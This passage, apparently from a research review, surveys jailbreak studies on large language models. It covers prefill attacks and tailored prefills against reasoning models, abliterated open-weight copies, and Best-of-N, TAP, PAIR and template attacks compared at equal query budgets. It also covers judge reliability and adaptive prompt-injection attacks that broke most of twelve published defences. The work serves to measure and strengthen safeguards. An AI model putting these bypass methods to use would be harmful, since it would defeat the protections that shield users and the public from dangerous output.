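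The effect of prefilling is clearest for Claude 3 Opus, where the template and the suffix from GPT-4 had failed on every request. The 100% success rate reported for Claude 2.1 took up to 100 attempts per request, and the true rate was lower because GPT-4, the judge, accepted many replies that were not real jailbreaks.

Li, Hu and colleagues tested six models that allowed prefilling in early 2025, using all 520 AdvBench requests. They compared one fixed prefill with an optimised one. In the optimised attack, a second language model reads the request, the current prefill and the target's reply, and writes a new prefill. A judge checks each reply, and the loop stops at the first success or after a set number of rounds. This resembles PAIR, except that the attacker rewrites the start of the answer instead of the prompt. The researchers also tried an existing attack that rewrites the request and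 sets it in an invented scenario, both alone and with the optimised prefill.

| Model | Fixed prefill | Optimised prefill | Rewritten request | Rewritten request and optimised prefill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 57.1% | 99.6% | 81.5% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.7% | 87.8% | 76.4% | 96.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 36.5% | 85.3% | 72.9% | 93.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91.0% | 99.2% | 89.6% | 99.6% |
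| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.0% | 12.2% | 63.7% | 85.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.1% | 22.7% | 37.7% | 76.9% |

Adapting the prefill raised the success rate considerably on the two Gemini models and DeepSeek V3, though some of the gain comes from having several tries at each request. On the two Claude models, prefilling did little alone but added 22 and 39 percentage points to the success rate of the rewritten request. This may help explain why the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 100% in one study and 22.7% in the other, since Andriushchenko and colleagues always combined prefilling with a template. Their requests and judge were also different.

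Claude's replies to the optimised prefills often broke off after a few words. Li and colleagues suspect that a separate detector cut them off. If so, part of the resistance shown in the table comes from the detector and would disappear if the same model ran without it.

### Fifty open-weight models

A user who runs a model locally can switch off any such detector, so open-weight models depend almost entirely on their own refusals. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) is the largest study of prefilling to date and tested 50 open-weight models from six providers. It used 23 strategies with five variants each, which gave the attacker 115 attempts at each of 179 requests. Most of the requests concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

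A language model without safeguards wrote the prefills for 20 of the strategies, and short programs produced those for the other three by garbling existing prefills. The wording varied with the request but not with the target model, so this part of the study measures static attacks.

Two judge models rated the replies without seeing the prefills. One scored how much a reply would help someone do harm, from 0 to 5, and the other gave a yes-or-no verdict. A reply counted as a success only if it got at least 4 from the first judge and a yes from the second. The researchers also sent every request 115 times with no prefill. Repetition alone was enough to get harmful replies from some models, including DeepSeek-R1, which produced one at least once for 83% of the requests.

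With the best single strategy and five attempts per request, prefilling succeeded on 74% of requests to GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% of requests to DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next Instruct. An attacker who tried all 115 prefills got a harmful reply to nearly every request on nearly every model. The lowest success rate was 75%, on Qwen3-Next Thinking. The baseline without prefilling had the same number of attempts, so chance and judging errors can't explain why prefilling did better on models that had consistently refused. DeepSeek-R1 and most of the Llama 3 and 4 models had often complied without prefilling, so for these models it mainly saved the attacker time.

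The strategies differed a great deal. These are averages over six large models.

| What the prefill does | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitates an internal system message | 73.7% |
| Cites an invented scholarly source on the topic | 67.5% |
| Signals that a further instruction follows | 67.3% |
| Agrees and names the request | 47.1% |
| Agrees in general terms | 19.6% |

Prefilling a general "yes", which is close to what suffix searches try to make the model say, succeeded on only a fifth of requests to these models. The original account of shallow alignment would lead one to expect more. Refusal training on recent models probably still works after a standard affirmative opening, though clearly not after a prefill that sets up a whole situation. A developer who tests only the obvious opening will therefore badly underestimate how vulnerable a model is to prefilling.

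Larger models were no safer than smaller ones. Within the Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS families, the attack success rate with all prefills was similar at every size, and in one Qwen3 series the larger models were more vulnerable. These rates were so close to 100% that they could hide differences between sizes, so a comparison with fewer attempts might still find some effect.

### Reasoning models and tailored prefills

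A reasoning model writes out its reasoning before its final answer, and an attacker can prefill either part. Struppek and colleagues mostly prefilled the reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3 models then typically wrote the harmful content in their reasoning, often in well-organised steps, but refused in the final answer. The researchers counted this as a successful attack. That is fair for a model on the attacker's own computer, where all the text is visible, but a service that hides the reasoning would have shown only the refusal.

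Prefilling the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, worked on only 25% of requests, even with all 115 prefills, because the model usually went on to explain why it couldn't help. When the researchers left the reasoning empty and prefilled the final answer instead, the success rate rose to at least 99%. But skipping the reasoning made the model less capable. Its score on a set of mathematics problems, normally 96.2%, fell by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost all of the strategies. That loss may not matter to an attacker who only wants facts, but it would matter for a request that takes several steps of thought.

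Struppek and colleagues avoided this problem by adapting the prefill to the model. They noticed that GPT-OSS-120B began its responses to borderline requests outside the test set with a short safety check, so they wrote a prefill that imitated such a check and ended in approval. This single strategy succeeded on 92.2% of requests, as many as the best strategy with empty reasoning. The harmful replies were longer, averaging 2,912 tokens compared with 1,754, and the mathematics score was only 4.8 points below normal.

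The same approach worked on Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant model in the study. The best general strategy had reached about 32% on this model. A prefill that imitated how it reasons about harm reached 54.8%, and ending the reasoning immediately after the prefill raised this to 83.8%. The researchers say they spent little effort on the wording. As with R2D2 in the 2024 experiments, the model had looked fairly robust but lost most of that advantage once researchers studied how it refused.

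It is unclear how much harm these rates represent, because nobody checked whether the replies were correct, and the requests were mostly general ones that called for little reasoning. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, raises a different concern about all tests that use prefilled text. If a model can tell that someone has inserted text into its answer, and acts on that, the test may not show how it behaves otherwise.

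### Defences against prefilling

Coalson and Hong's own defence, fail-closed alignment, aims to give a model several independent ways to refuse. In many models, blocking a single direction in the internal activations is enough to switch off refusals. Their method finds that direction, blocks it and trains the model until it refuses anyway. It then finds the direction behind the new refusals, blocks both and trains again, for ten rounds.

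The training used no prefills. Coalson and Hong tested the trained models by fixing the first 5 to 25 tokens of an affirmative answer, and the average ASR over five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%. That average represents none of the models well, since the ASR was at most 5.5% on three of them but remained between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B had been the most robust of the five against six prompt-based attacks, with an average ASR of 0.5%, so resistance to jailbreak prompts is evidently a poor guide to resistance to prefilling.

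Consistency training aims to make a model respond to a prefilled request as it would to the same request without the prefill. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) take the model's token probabilities at the start of a normal answer and train the model to give similar probabilities at every position in the prefill. Since its normal answer to a harmful request starts with a refusal, the model learns to start refusing at any point in the prefill.

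The paper measured how much prefilling raised compliance above its normal level. This increase fell from 52% to 0% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 36% to 0% on Gemma-3-27B, though another table in the paper gives Gemma's starting figure as 52%. With only 50 test cases, a true rate of a few per cent would be easy to miss.

Two variants that compared the model's internal states on the prompt, instead of its output probabilities, gave little or no protection. A language model processes text from left to right, and the prefill comes after the prompt, so those states were identical with and without the prefill and the training had nothing to correct.

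Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, used a tool that translates a model's internal states into words. As the model read the prefill, they tracked one signal for harmfulness (words such as "illegal") and one for refusal (words such as "sorry"). Both faded as the prefill went on. By the end, the refusal signal had dropped to the level of a harmless request but the harmfulness signal had not, so the model still represented the request as harmful but was no longer close to refusing it.

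The defence needs no training. It records the model's refusal and harmfulness signals at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, before the prefill can affect them. If neither is high, it does not intervene. Otherwise it sets a target for the refusal signal based on whichever signal was stronger, and raises the refusal signal whenever it falls below that target, during the prefill and while the model writes. On one model, leaving harmfulness out of the target raised the success rate of long prefills from no more than 1% to between 9% and 24%. Running the defence on every request, including harmless ones, cut the same model's score on a mathematics test from 87% to 43%.

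| Defence | Test | Undefended | Defended | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | 1 model, 5 to 40 tokens | 42% to 57% | 3% to 5% | in the weights |
| Fail-closed alignment | 5 models, 5 to 25 tokens | 49.6% on average | 21.7% on average | in the weights |
| Consistency training | 2 models, varied prefills | 36% and 52% (extra compliance) | 0% | in the weights |
| J-Anchor | 4 models, 500 tokens | 82% to 94% | 0% to 11.5% | while the model runs |

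*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) relies on a similar observation. Its method reinserts the marker for the assistant's turn partway through an answer, which makes the model's own assessment of harm easy to read at that point. Yang and colleagues compared one version of it with their own method, J-Anchor, on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The Any-Depth Alignment version refused 26% to 48% of them and J-Anchor refused 6% to 16%, but a second judge put the Any-Depth Alignment rate at only 12% to 20%. J-Anchor does better on this measure, but how much better depends a good deal on the judge.

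None of these tests used prefills optimised against the defence. Given how well tailored prefills worked against Qwen3-Next Thinking, a determined attacker might exceed these low rates.

### When the attacker already has the weights

J-Anchor and *Any-Depth Alignment* run alongside the model, so they can protect a hosted service, but anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. One objection is that prefilling adds little risk in that case, because the same person could also fine-tune the refusals away.

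Removing the refusals is easy. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six training steps. Many users wouldn't have to fine-tune a model themselves, because other people publish "abliterated" copies of popular models, with the refusal direction edited out of the weights. Struppek and colleagues tested such copies with five attempts per request and no prefill, and measured success rates of 78.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, 91.6% for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 98.3% for GPT-OSS-120B. These rates are roughly what all the prefills together had achieved on the original models.

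A judge model preferred the abliterated copies' answers to those of the prefilled originals in 85.8% of comparisons for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92.2% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. But for GPT-OSS-120B, it preferred the prefilled original's answers in 86.9% of comparisons.

Prefilling, however, takes fewer resources and less skill than retraining. Retraining requires harmful examples, some knowledge of training and enough hardware. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, which take up about 336 gigabytes even at four bits each, and training a model normally needs considerably more memory than running it. Prefilling takes a few lines of code and no extra memory. Struppek and colleagues also note that several providers' APIs support prefilling, so it can work for people who rent access to an open-weight model without having the weights.

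This reply is convincing only about some attackers. Someone who can find and run an abliterated copy gains little from prefilling, and with Qwen3-Next, prefilling would probably give them worse answers. Prefilling adds more risk just after a model's release, before anyone has published such a copy, and on hosted services that let users write the start of the answer. None of these studies measured how many people the cost of retraining deters, so the size of the added risk is a matter of judgement.

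## Comparisons of fixed and adaptive attacks at equal query budgets

An attacker who tries 115 prefills may succeed because one of them suits the model, or because 115 is a lot of tries. Most comparisons of static and adaptive attacks have the same ambiguity. A static prompt usually gets one try, while PAIR sends dozens of queries and random search sends thousands, so the adaptive attack could win by learning from the model's responses or just by trying more often. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such comparisons to a medical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another.

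### The chance of at least one success

Suppose a single attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, so it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the probability that k of them all fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a prompt gets the bookshop's assistant to name the murderer 2% of the time (an invented figure), a customer who sends it 10 times has an 18% chance of a spoiler, and one who sends it 100 times has an 87% chance. The chance rises only through repetition, since the customer hasn't improved the prompt or learned anything about the assistant.

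Attempts are not always independent. Repeating a prompt achieves almost nothing if the service always returns the most likely token. A provider may suspend the account after a few suspicious requests. With PAIR, each prompt depends on the previous reply, so p changes between attempts and should rise if the prompts are improving.

The formula also misleads when p is an average over requests of unequal difficulty. Suppose the customer's prompt works 4% of the time on half of the novels and 0.01% of the time on the other half. The average is still about 2%, but 100 attempts per novel would yield spoilers for only about half of the novels, and 1,000 attempts for about 55%. Unequal difficulty probably explains why one version of the 2024 transfer attack on Claude 2.0 rose from 2% at the first attempt to only 48% within 100, rather than the 87% the formula gives.

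*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in attacks on several commercial models with 159 HarmBench requests. For each request, the chance that every attempt fails fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate across all requests fell much more slowly, because attacks on a few very hard requests kept failing long after attacks on the others had succeeded.

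A defence's average block rate can mislead for the same reason. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) compares two defences for Gemma-2-9B against attackers with 100 attempts per request. SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts, and a separate filter model stopped 95.6%. If all requests were equally hard, attackers would succeed within 100 attempts on about 18% of requests against SAGE and 99% against the filter. In fact they succeeded on at least 12 requests against SAGE and 10 against the filter. The filter's failures must have been concentrated on a few requests that got through repeatedly.

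### Best-of-N sampling

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price et al., 2024) describes an attack that makes small random changes to the spelling and capitalisation of a request, sends the result, and repeats this until a judge reports a harmful reply or N attempts have failed. The attack uses the replies only to decide when to stop. This makes it a useful control for adaptive attacks, because if an adaptive attack can't beat Best-of-N with the same number of calls, the comparison gives little evidence that its feedback helps.

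Best-of-N tried up to 10,000 variants of each request and succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. A single unaltered request to Claude succeeded 0.6% of the time. The first 100 variants were enough for 41% of requests to Claude and 50% of requests to GPT-4o, and cost $9 in total on GPT-4o.

The random changes added a good deal to the effect of repetition. With 500 attempts each, Best-of-N reached a 56% success rate on GPT-4o, 22 times the rate for resending the unaltered request. But the successful prompts worked only about 30% of the time when Hughes and colleagues sent them again, so the first success had often been partly luck.

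The success rate rose with N roughly as

−log(ASR) ≈ a × N^(−b)

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 attempts to forecast the rate at 10,000, and were off by 4.4 percentage points on average for text prompts. The forecasts tended to be too low for the models that turned out to be most vulnerable.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, start from the differences between requests instead. They describe the spread of p over requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate its shape from n attempts per request. The forecast for a larger number N is then

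ASR(N) ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR(n)) × (n/N)^α

A small α means many requests are very hard, so the success rate rises slowly with extra attempts. For example, if an attack reaches 60% after 100 attempts and α is 0.4 (invented numbers), it should reach about 84% after 1,000. In the paper's tests, forecasts of the success rate at 1,000 attempts, based on the first 100, had an average error of 1.66 points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method.

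Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law behind both forecasts. In Biroli's model the exponent grows slowly with N, so a developer who extends a fixed power law far enough will underestimate a persistent attacker. The low forecasts for vulnerable models fit this view. Biroli's model extrapolated well from 100 attempts to 10,000, but most of the experiments added noise directly to the input of small open-weight models, which an outsider can't do to a commercial model.

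Biroli also separates the number of prompt variants from the number of replies to each. Some variants are more likely to succeed than others, so replies to the same variant are not fully independent attempts. Biroli's model doesn't cover adaptive searches such as PAIR or GCG.

### Eleven attacks with the same number of calls

He, Wen and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Fair ASR*. They ran 11 black-box attacks on 200 HarmBench requests and five models, with at most 100 calls to the target per request. Every reply counted as a call, including refusals and replies used to warm up an attack. They stopped an attack on a request at its first success and recorded the share of requests broken within each budget from 1 to 100 calls. The judge was Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta.

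On Llama-3.1-8B, the better attack depended on the query budget. TAP, which extends PAIR by building a tree of rewritten prompts and pruning the weak branches, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within 5 calls, against 43.5% for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, TAP reached 91.5% and Best-of-N 96.0%. The gap at 100 calls is only nine requests, so the evidence that TAP lost its lead is stronger than the evidence that Best-of-N overtook it.

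Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal on GPT-4.1 mini. Random changes to the prompt did worse at first than an attack that uses a trained prompt generator, but overtook it by the fifteenth attempt.

He and colleagues also ran the comparison on the 100 JailbreakBench requests. These are averages over the five models.

| Calls allowed | ReNeLLM | TAP | Best-of-N | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
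| 5 | 83.8% | 36.4% | 27.2% | 29.8% |
| 10 | 92.4% | 45.2% | 38.4% | 36.8% |
| 30 | 97.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% | 43.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 71.6% | 78.6% | 54.4% |

The first row can't reflect learning from the target's replies to a request, because the target hasn't replied to it yet. ReNeLLM has a language model rewrite each request, then places the result in a prepared scenario. Its large lead in that row comes from better opening prompts. TAP's early lead over Best-of-N also starts at the first call.

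PAIR's results over its first few calls look more like learning. Five independent attempts, each with a 0.8% success rate, would succeed on at most about 4% of requests. PAIR reached 29.8%, so its later prompts must have been better than its first. This doesn't prove that the target's replies helped, since rewriting the request without reading them might have worked nearly as well. Testing that would require running the same attacker with the replies hidden, which this comparison did not do.

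The benefit of adaptation also varied with the target model. Within 100 calls, TAP succeeded on 85.0% of the HarmBench requests against GPT-4o, compared with 54.5% for Best-of-N. Against GPT-OSS-120B, TAP succeeded on 22.5%, compared with 71.0% for Best-of-N. He et al. suggest that the GPT-OSS models refuse in such uniform language that they give AutoDAN-Turbo, another adaptive attack, little to learn from. This may also explain TAP's low success rate on GPT-OSS-120B.

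Other evidence suggests that choosing changes carefully helps most when queries are scarce. Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Tokens Are Created Equal*, use an open-weight model to estimate which words in a request trigger a refusal, and rewrite only those parts. Their attack reached an 84% success rate on GPT-4o within 25 queries, and they report gains of 20% to 40% over earlier methods at that budget. However, much of the information that guides the attack comes from the open-weight model, without querying the target.

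### How fixed templates beat adaptive searches

The strongest evidence against the usual argument for adaptive attacks comes from CodeAttack, a set of eight fixed templates that present a request as a programming task. The table gives average success rates on the HarmBench requests across the five models.

| Attack | What changes between calls | ASR | Calls used on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | the rewritten request and its scenario | 98.7% | 3.9 |
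| CodeAttack | the next of 8 fixed templates | 90.7% | at most 8 |
| CipherChat | the next of 5 fixed encodings | 88.5% | at most 5 |
| Best-of-N | random changes to the text | 81.3% | 42.5 |
| TAP | rewrites chosen from a tree | 70.3% | 40.3 |
| PAIR | a rewrite based on the last reply | 60.8% | 47.8 |
| DeepInception | the next of 8 fixed fictional frames | 24.1% | at most 8 |

CodeAttack is static in that its wording, apart from the request itself, was fixed before the test and is the same for every model. But the attacker tries eight templates in turn and stops at the first that works, so 90.7% is a best-of-eight rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single template had a 62% success rate at the first call, and PAIR and Best-of-N were still below that after ten calls.

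The budget also leaves out the work of writing the templates and choosing which to keep, which people did before the test began. He et al. acknowledge that the number of target calls doesn't measure this effort. PAIR has to search during the test, so every failed attempt counts toward its budget.

A fixed template can beat an adaptive search if it starts with a much higher success probability p. Refusal training probably covers plain-language requests better than requests written as code. A search that keeps rewording a request in plain language may use all 100 calls without trying code.

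The search also depends on the model that writes the prompts, here the small Qwen2.5-7B. When He and colleagues replaced it with a Mistral model of the same size, PAIR's average rose from 60.8% to 65.4%, and the average for AutoDAN, which evolves hand-written prompts, rose from 27.7% to 49.0%. The comparison therefore shows that these adaptive attacks, with these settings, were weaker than a good set of templates. It provides little evidence about the best an adaptive attacker could do, since one could start with all eight templates and continue from the most promising.

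Fixed templates are also unreliable as a class. DeepInception's eight templates succeeded on 56.5% of requests to Llama-3.1-8B but only 3.5% of requests to the 70-billion-parameter version. CodeAttack did much better, which nobody could have predicted from the number of templates alone.

### A combined attack on newer models

He and colleagues then combined elements of the more efficient attacks into a new one, which calls a rewriting model once for each call to the target. They tested it with the 100 JailbreakBench requests and a limit of 20 target calls, against GPT-5 from 2025 and two models from early 2026. GPT-4o was the judge, and only its top score counted as a success.

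| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined attack | 85% | 80% | 46% |
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% |
| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% |
| Best-of-N | 7% | 2% | 12% |

CodeAttack's success rate fell sharply on these models. The stricter judge can explain only a small part of the drop, because the same change lowered CodeAttack's rate on the two GPT-OSS models by just 3 and 6 points. The newer models, or the filters around them, evidently handle these old templates much better. A tester who used only the templates would have judged Gemini 3.1 Pro fairly safe, but a different attack with a similar budget succeeded on four out of five requests.

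The combined attack wasn't the most successful version on every model. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing one component raised the success rate from 46% to 57%, and the share of calls that the service marked as filtered fell from 40.4% to 15.1%. With 100 requests, some of the 11-point gain could be due to chance. The component had helped on GPT-5 and Gemini.

### Counting calls or computation

A query budget that counts only target calls leaves out the attacker's other work, such as calls to a rewriting model. On Llama-3.1-8B, ReNeLLM needed one target call to pass a 60% success rate but made an average of 17.46 rewriting calls. PAIR needed 13 target calls and an average of 7.14 rewriting calls. ReNeLLM is preferable if target calls are expensive or closely watched, and PAIR may be cheaper if most of the attacker's spending is on rewriting.

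Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, propose to put all of this on one scale by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic steps of arithmetic in a computer. They estimate the cost of running a model as

FLOPs ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the operations used by the target, the attacker's own model and the judge, as well as those used to compute any gradients. An 8-billion-parameter model needs about 4 trillion operations (4 TFLOPs) to process 250 tokens. Counting operations matters most for GCG, because each step counts as only one query but evaluates 128 candidate suffixes in their tests.

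Attacks can rank differently by success rate at a fixed query budget than by the compute they need. On one version of Tulu 3, an open-weight model, PAIR succeeded on 75% of requests within 10 queries, against 67% for an attack that draws at random from eight templates and encodings. But the template attack needed about 41 TFLOPs per request to reach a 50% success rate, while PAIR needed about 80. GCG did worse than both, with a 52% success rate within 10 queries and 521 TFLOPs per request to reach 50%.

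He et al. measured budgets in calls to the target model because every black-box attack has to make them, anyone can count them, and services restrict them through rate limits and account suspensions. An outsider can't calculate the FLOPs of a closed model because its size is secret. Two attacks with equal FLOPs might also send the target very different numbers of suspicious requests.

The number of calls is usually the better measure for attacks on a commercial service. Someone running an open-weight model at home has no account to lose, so computation is closer to a measure of what the attack actually requires.

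### How the judge affects the result

Larger query budgets give the judge more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1 in 100 refusals as harmful, and its errors are independent. If a model refuses all 100 attempts at a request, there is still a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) that the judge records at least one success.

Hughes and colleagues read every reply that their classifier flagged, to rule out false positives. This correction undercounted successes, because the search had already stopped at the false positive and later attempts might have succeeded. They blame this for an apparent ceiling in the results for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

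*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with the majority verdict of three people on 596 model answers. Precision is the share of a judge's "harmful" verdicts that people agreed with, and recall is the share of harmful answers the judge caught.

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's trained classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted to judge | 0.810 | 0.648 |
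| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted to judge | 0.940 | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted to judge | 0.889 | 0.059 |

The classifier missed little but raised false alarms, so it inflates success rates, while the general-purpose models missed much of the harm. Gao suggests multiplying a reported ASR by the judge's precision, which is reasonable for the classifier. A judge with low recall also needs a division:

true ASR ≈ reported ASR × precision / recall

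With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, the correction would raise a reported 10% to about 54%. A correction this large is unreliable because the judge's precision and recall depend on the model and attack that produced the answers. These three judges were also small models with prompts that Gao hadn't tuned, so larger judges may do better.

Judges disagree partly because they use different criteria for success. *PandaGuard* (2025) compares three language-model judges with a rule that looks for refusal phrases. The rule gave much higher success rates, and its agreement with the language models was only 0.071 to 0.126, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Chao and colleagues preferred a judge with few false alarms for JailbreakBench, accepting that it might lower the success rates of all attacks. *ShallowDefend* (2026) finds only moderate correlations even between the verdicts of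 different language models.

An answer can also satisfy a strict judge and still be nearly useless. He and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the replies again with StrongREJECT, a 0-to-1 scoring guide that accounts for how specific and convincing an answer is. CodeAttack succeeded on 11 of 100 requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its average score over all 100 was 0.014, so the 11 successes averaged at most 0.13 each.

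*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) reports that, across 10 attacks and 25 models, a StrongREJECT judge consistently gave lower success rates than HarmBench's classifier. The size of the gap depended on the attack and the model, so switching judges could change the rankings.

On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the combined attack had a slightly higher success rate than TAP (46% to 43%), but TAP had the higher average StrongREJECT score (0.584 to 0.463). TAP's 43 successes could have contributed at most 0.43 to its average, so the rest must have come from answers that fell short of the top mark but still had some content. An attacker who can piece together partial answers might therefore prefer TAP.

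## Re-tests of published defences with adaptive attackers

Most of the attacks compared so far had to overcome only the model's own refusals, but developers also put defences around a model. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, re-tested 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adapted attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the defences.

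Only two of the 12 tests concerned jailbreaks. The other ten concerned prompt injection, in which someone plants an instruction in material that the model reads while working for somebody else. For example, a supplier might email the bookshop and tell its assistant to order 500 copies of the supplier's novel. In most of these tests, the ASR is the share of scenarios in which the model carries out the planted instruction.

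### One loop, run four ways

Nasr and colleagues describe most adaptive attacks as a loop with four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate prompts.
2. Score each candidate by sending it to the defended system and rating the result.
3. Select the most promising candidates.
4. Update the pool of candidates, or the method that writes them, and start again.

Random search on a suffix and PAIR both fit this description. The team ran four versions of the loop and chose the ones most likely to work against each defence.

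The gradient version was ordinary GCG. The team used it against only one defence, because they consider gradient methods still unreliable on text.

In the reinforcement-learning version, a language model without safety training wrote the candidate attacks. It was given the method section of the paper that proposed the defence. In each of five rounds, it sent a candidate and received the response and its score. The team ran 32 such sessions per test case and adjusted the attacker's weights to favour candidates that scored well. Against one defence, the scores stayed low for much of the training, so a tester who stopped early would have called it robust, but the scores rose sharply once a few attempts had partly worked.

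The search version did not update the attacker's weights. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, eight at a time, and a second model rated the results from 1 to 10 with written explanations. The program kept good candidates of different lengths and styles to avoid filling the pool with near-copies. It could send up to 800 queries per scenario. The team considered log-probabilities of little use as a score here and relied on the written feedback. That is plausible for an agent, because success depends on a series of actions rather than the first word of a reply.

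People ran the fourth version by hand, in a contest with $20,000 in prizes.

### Results for the twelve defences

Some of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to set trusted text apart, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two defences as little as 1% of the time, but the search attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning bypassed RPO, a system prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks, on 98% of requests, and GCG bypassed it on 96%.

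Other defences train the model on examples of attacks. Adaptive attacks on Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100% on HarmBench requests. Against MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained to ignore planted instructions, the ASR was 96%, up from the 2% originally reported.

Detectors are separate classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. When protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro, three of the four detectors let through about 90% or more of attacks, and the best, PIGuard, let through 71%. The last two defences, Data Sentinel and MELON, rely on a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel failed in every case. MELON had an ASR of 76% on Llama-3.3-70B when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% when the attacker knew its design. This 19-point difference is the study's most direct measure of how much knowing about a defence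 helps an attacker.

The next table gives results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent handles work such as email, calendars and travel. The last column is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
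| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI detector | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

In the first row, the fixed attack never succeeded on GPT-5 Mini even without a defence, while the search succeeded on 75% of scenarios. This affects how to interpret the headline figures, because a large gap between a fixed and an adaptive attack can appear even when there is no defence. Spotlighting's 1% ASR under the fixed attack was also measured on MetaSecAlign, which had an ASR of only 5% under the same attack without spotlighting. On Gemini, spotlighting barely helped even against the fixed attack.

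A fairer measure of a defence is how far it lowers the success rate of the same adaptive attack. On Gemini, PIGuard lowered it by 29 points, but the agent then completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. The Protect AI detector reduced ordinary task completion as much and lowered the attack success rate by only 10 points. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. The Gemini results fit that conclusion, but on GPT-5 Mini spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. That is a difference of about 22 of the 80 scenarios, which is too large for sampling error alone. However, the attack's search varies a good deal from run to run, and the team ran it once per scenario.

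### The human contest

More than 500 people took part in the contest, which had 40 challenges on AgentDojo tasks. Participants wrote a planted instruction, watched the agent's reasoning and actions as it ran, and revised the text. The organisers did not reveal the models' names or which challenges had a defence. Shorter prompts scored higher, so participants had a reason to keep refining attacks that had already succeeded. They produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting, 178 against prompt sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

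The contest and the automated search overlapped on 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 20 (69%). This comparison favours the people, because up to a few hundred of them worked independently on each scenario and the search had a single run. But of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded on 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

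Success per submission is harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning on, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it, so MELON evidently made attacks harder. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate rose from 28.8% without spotlighting to 43.7% with it. Spotlighting seems unlikely to have helped the attackers. Participants may have reused prompts from the matching undefended challenge, and the mix of skill levels may also have differed.

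### The four lessons

Nasr and colleagues warn that small, fixed test sets mislead people who test defences, because designers often build or train a defence on the same kind of examples. In most of machine learning, a model that overfits to known cases is still of some use, but an attacker will look for the cases that the designer didn't include. The team found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break.

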